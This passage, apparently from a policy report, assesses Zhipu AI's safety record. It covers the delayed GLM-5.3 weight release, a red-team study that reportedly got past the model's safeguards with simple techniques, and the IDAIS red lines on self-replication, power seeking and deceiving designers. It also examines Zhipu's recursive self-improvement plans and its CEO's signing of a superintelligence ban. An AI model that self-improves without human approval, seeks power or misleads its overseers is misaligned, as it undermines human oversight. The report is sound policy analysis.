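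A published threshold would have shown where Zhipu drew the line, though it would not have settled how to balance these uses. Zhipu could have said, for example, that it would not release the weights of any model that can reliably break into a fully updated web browser without human help. Outsiders could then have tested GLM-5.2 against that rule. A meaningful test of an open-weight model would have to include versions with the refusals stripped out, because stripping them out is a foreseeable misuse.

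### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu disclosed more about its next model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu also published hacking scores, including 54.4% on a test of building working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

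A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying open weights. The researcher, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), saw the delay as a sign that Chinese risk management was becoming more sophisticated. Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but only the training carries over to downloaded copies.

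The safeguards still seem to have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them most of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu with a commercial interest in the comparison, though anyone with the weights can repeat the tests.

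The delay is the closest Zhipu has come to following the procedure it promised in Seoul. The company identified a severe risk, held back a release and brought in outsiders. But it announced the length of the delay before the tests were finished, and it did not say what result would have made it withhold the weights longer.

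## The two statements Zhang signed in his own name

Zhang has personally signed two international statements on the dangers of advanced AI. The first, from March 2024, proposes five red lines that no AI system should cross. The second, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Both are relevant to Zhipu's current research because the company wants its models to help train their successors.

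### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted the second with the Beijing Academy of AI on 10 and 11 March 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The scientists agreed on a statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives the next day.

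The signatories included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Zhang Peng was one of a few from Chinese companies, along with ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, and the chief executive of RealAI, Tian Tian. Tang Jie did not sign this statement but signed the next one in the series, in Venice that September. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024).

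In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five lines and planned to add more later:

- Self-copying and self-improvement: an AI must not be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
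- Weapons: no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

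Most of these lines limit what a system can do, not just what it does. That is a demanding standard for an open-weight developer, because a downloaded copy keeps all the model's abilities. The cyberattack line is closest to the models Zhipu has already released, since the company itself warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws. Its test scores make it reasonable to ask whether it could complete a seriously damaging attack without human help, but they do not show that it could.

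### What the Beijing statement asks of governments and developers

The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Registration would let a government see the most advanced AI within its borders and stop people from distributing or running a dangerous model. Countries would adopt matching rules, and an international audit would check them. A country whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets for its AI.

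China's registration rules for public chatbots cover part of this, but they wouldn't cover a very powerful model that a company trained and used only internally. Registration would also do little about an open-weight model once people in other countries had downloaded it.

Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. Zhipu has not done this publicly, and it has no published safety framework in which to do it.

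The signatories also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhipu does not appear to have published its own share. According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, it plans to spend about 60% of the roughly HK$39.3 billion it raised in September 2026 on new models, self-training and computing power, 15% on expansion and acquisitions, and 25% on working capital and improving its finances. The plan has no separate share for safety, though some of the research money may go to it. The ten billion that Tang promised for interpretability might bring Zhipu close to a third, depending on the currency and on how much it spends on other research.

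### Self-training and the first red line

Zhipu's largest research bet is what it calls full self-training. The next GLM model would train in an environment built by the previous one, forming a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps produce a better one. According to 量子位, the loop has three parts:

- Models generate training data, partly by competing against each other. Rules, test runs, other models and human spot checks then filter the results.
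- Agents turn real-world jobs into training exercises. They attempt each job themselves, write a program to check the answer, and confirm that the exercise is solvable.
- Models improve the software that trains and runs them.

This is still mostly a plan. 陈 (2026), in *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI*, reported that Zhipu "will explore" such a loop and build it gradually.

The first red line allows AI to improve itself if people explicitly approve and assist, so Zhipu would breach it only if that approval or assistance were missing.

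The best evidence so far is an experiment Tang described on 17 September 2026. An agent running on GLM-5.3 built and tuned the software that serves another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. In under two weeks it tripled the amount of work the cluster could handle, according to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026).

According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), the agent rarely got stuck because it could not write the code. More often, it did not know why a change had made things worse. A 20% drop in output did not show which part of the system was at fault, and a full test took hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore gave the agent quick, narrow tests that showed whether a calculation was right, where the time was going and which option ran faster. In one case, the agent found that a lock in the program was preventing the system from moving data and scheduling other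 work at the same time. Fixing this cut the overhead of moving data from over 30% to under 1%.

Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. People still set the goals, built the environment that gives the agent feedback, and reviewed every high-risk change. Zhipu's GLM team added that the system could not yet design and train the next model entirely by itself. On this account, the experiment did not cross the line, because people approved and assisted.

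However, that account comes from the company, and a promise to review high-risk changes implies that some changes go through without review. 凤凰网's report of the post does not explain who decides which changes are risky. The loop may soon extend beyond serving software. According to Yicai, Tang's post noted that each task an agent completes can become a training ground for its successor.

The longer-term plan is harder to reconcile with the red line. At Zhipu's half-year results in August, managers said the biggest challenge of full self-training is whether a model can judge itself, decide when to stop training and correct its own mistakes, according to 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026). In his July letter, Tang also looked forward to progress that human engineers no longer slow down. The red line requires human assistance as well as approval. A person could still approve each training run at the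 start, but Zhipu is trying to reduce the need for human assistance.

Tang, Zhipu's chief scientist, has acknowledged part of this problem. Li (2026) reported on 2 November, in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, that Tang saw recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and thought it could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight. Tang therefore sees a danger in the company's main research programme, though this doesn't show what Zhang thinks.

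Zhipu could make its compliance much easier to judge by publishing a list of decisions that only people may make. The list might include starting a large training run, changing what a model is trained to do, and giving a new model control over more computing power.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the AI Safety Index, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its one-sentence demand is for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and wide agreement among scientists that the work will be safe and controllable. The statement does not specify who would impose the ban or how anyone would measure consensus or public support.

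More than 71,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, so all four founders of the dialogues Zhang Peng had joined in Beijing are signatories with him.

The evidence that Zhang signed comes from the institute. Its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, sent around the end of October 2025, lists "Peng Zhang" among the AI executives who had signed. The name is common, but the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) identifies him as Z.ai's chief executive. The institute counted six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. It found no signatories from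 Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The institute's July 2026 index still lists Zhang as the only chief executive to have signed among the nine companies it covers.

The same organization produced all of these records, so they are not independent of one another. They are probably right, though, because Zhipu answered the institute's 2026 survey and could easily have corrected a mistake about its own chief executive.

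Zhang's reasons are less clear. The institute's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), quotes about a dozen people but does not name him. The nearest thing to an explanation is his remark to reporters, three weeks before the launch, that superintelligence was too vague a concept to put a date on. He may have signed because he thought it was far away, or because he thought it was dangerous regardless of when it might arrive.

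The announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nothing Zhipu has released comes close to that. But the statement covers development as well as release, and it does not define when work on ordinary models becomes development of superintelligence. A narrow reading would let Zhipu continue for years, while a broad one would cover any programme aimed at superintelligence, even at an early stage.

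### Supporting a ban while competing

A chief executive can sincerely support a ban that binds everyone and still compete until it exists. If Zhipu stopped alone, its competitors would carry on and the world might be no safer, a problem that a ban on everyone would remove. The statement also calls for a prohibition, but not for signatories to stop work in the meantime. Russell, who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, which is easier for a developer to support.

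Leaders of American laboratories have taken a similar position. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them, although his company competes at the frontier. Zhang went further than they did by signing a call for an actual ban.

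The less flattering reading is that signing required no sacrifice from Zhang and changed nothing. Zhipu has since raised billions of dollars and made self-improving models its main research goal. In the July letter that 36氪 published, Tang described the road from AGI to superintelligence as already open and the coming wave as irreversible. To him, anything short of the summit would be failure. A company that expected or wanted a ban would probably not describe its future that way.

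The clearest conflict is over the order of events. Under the statement, no one would develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be built safely. In Changsha, a year after signing, Zhang presented Tang's programme as the way to AGI. That programme would advance superintelligence and superalignment together, so a company could be well on its way to superintelligence before anyone knew whether the safety research had worked.

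Another possible explanation is that Zhang does not take superintelligence very seriously. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies are now "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Zhang's prediction that AI would still fall far short of people in many areas in 2030 fits that description, but Tang's letter does not, because it treats superintelligence as the next stage after AGI.

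Zhang's signature is still unusual, and probably carries some risk for the head of a company that asks investors to fund ever more capable models. The collective reading explains how he could sign in good faith without slowing Zhipu down. But it would be more convincing if he had also argued publicly for the ban, asked Beijing to negotiate one, or said what evidence would persuade him that superintelligence was safe to build. Without any of that, his signature is a poor guide to what Zhipu will do.
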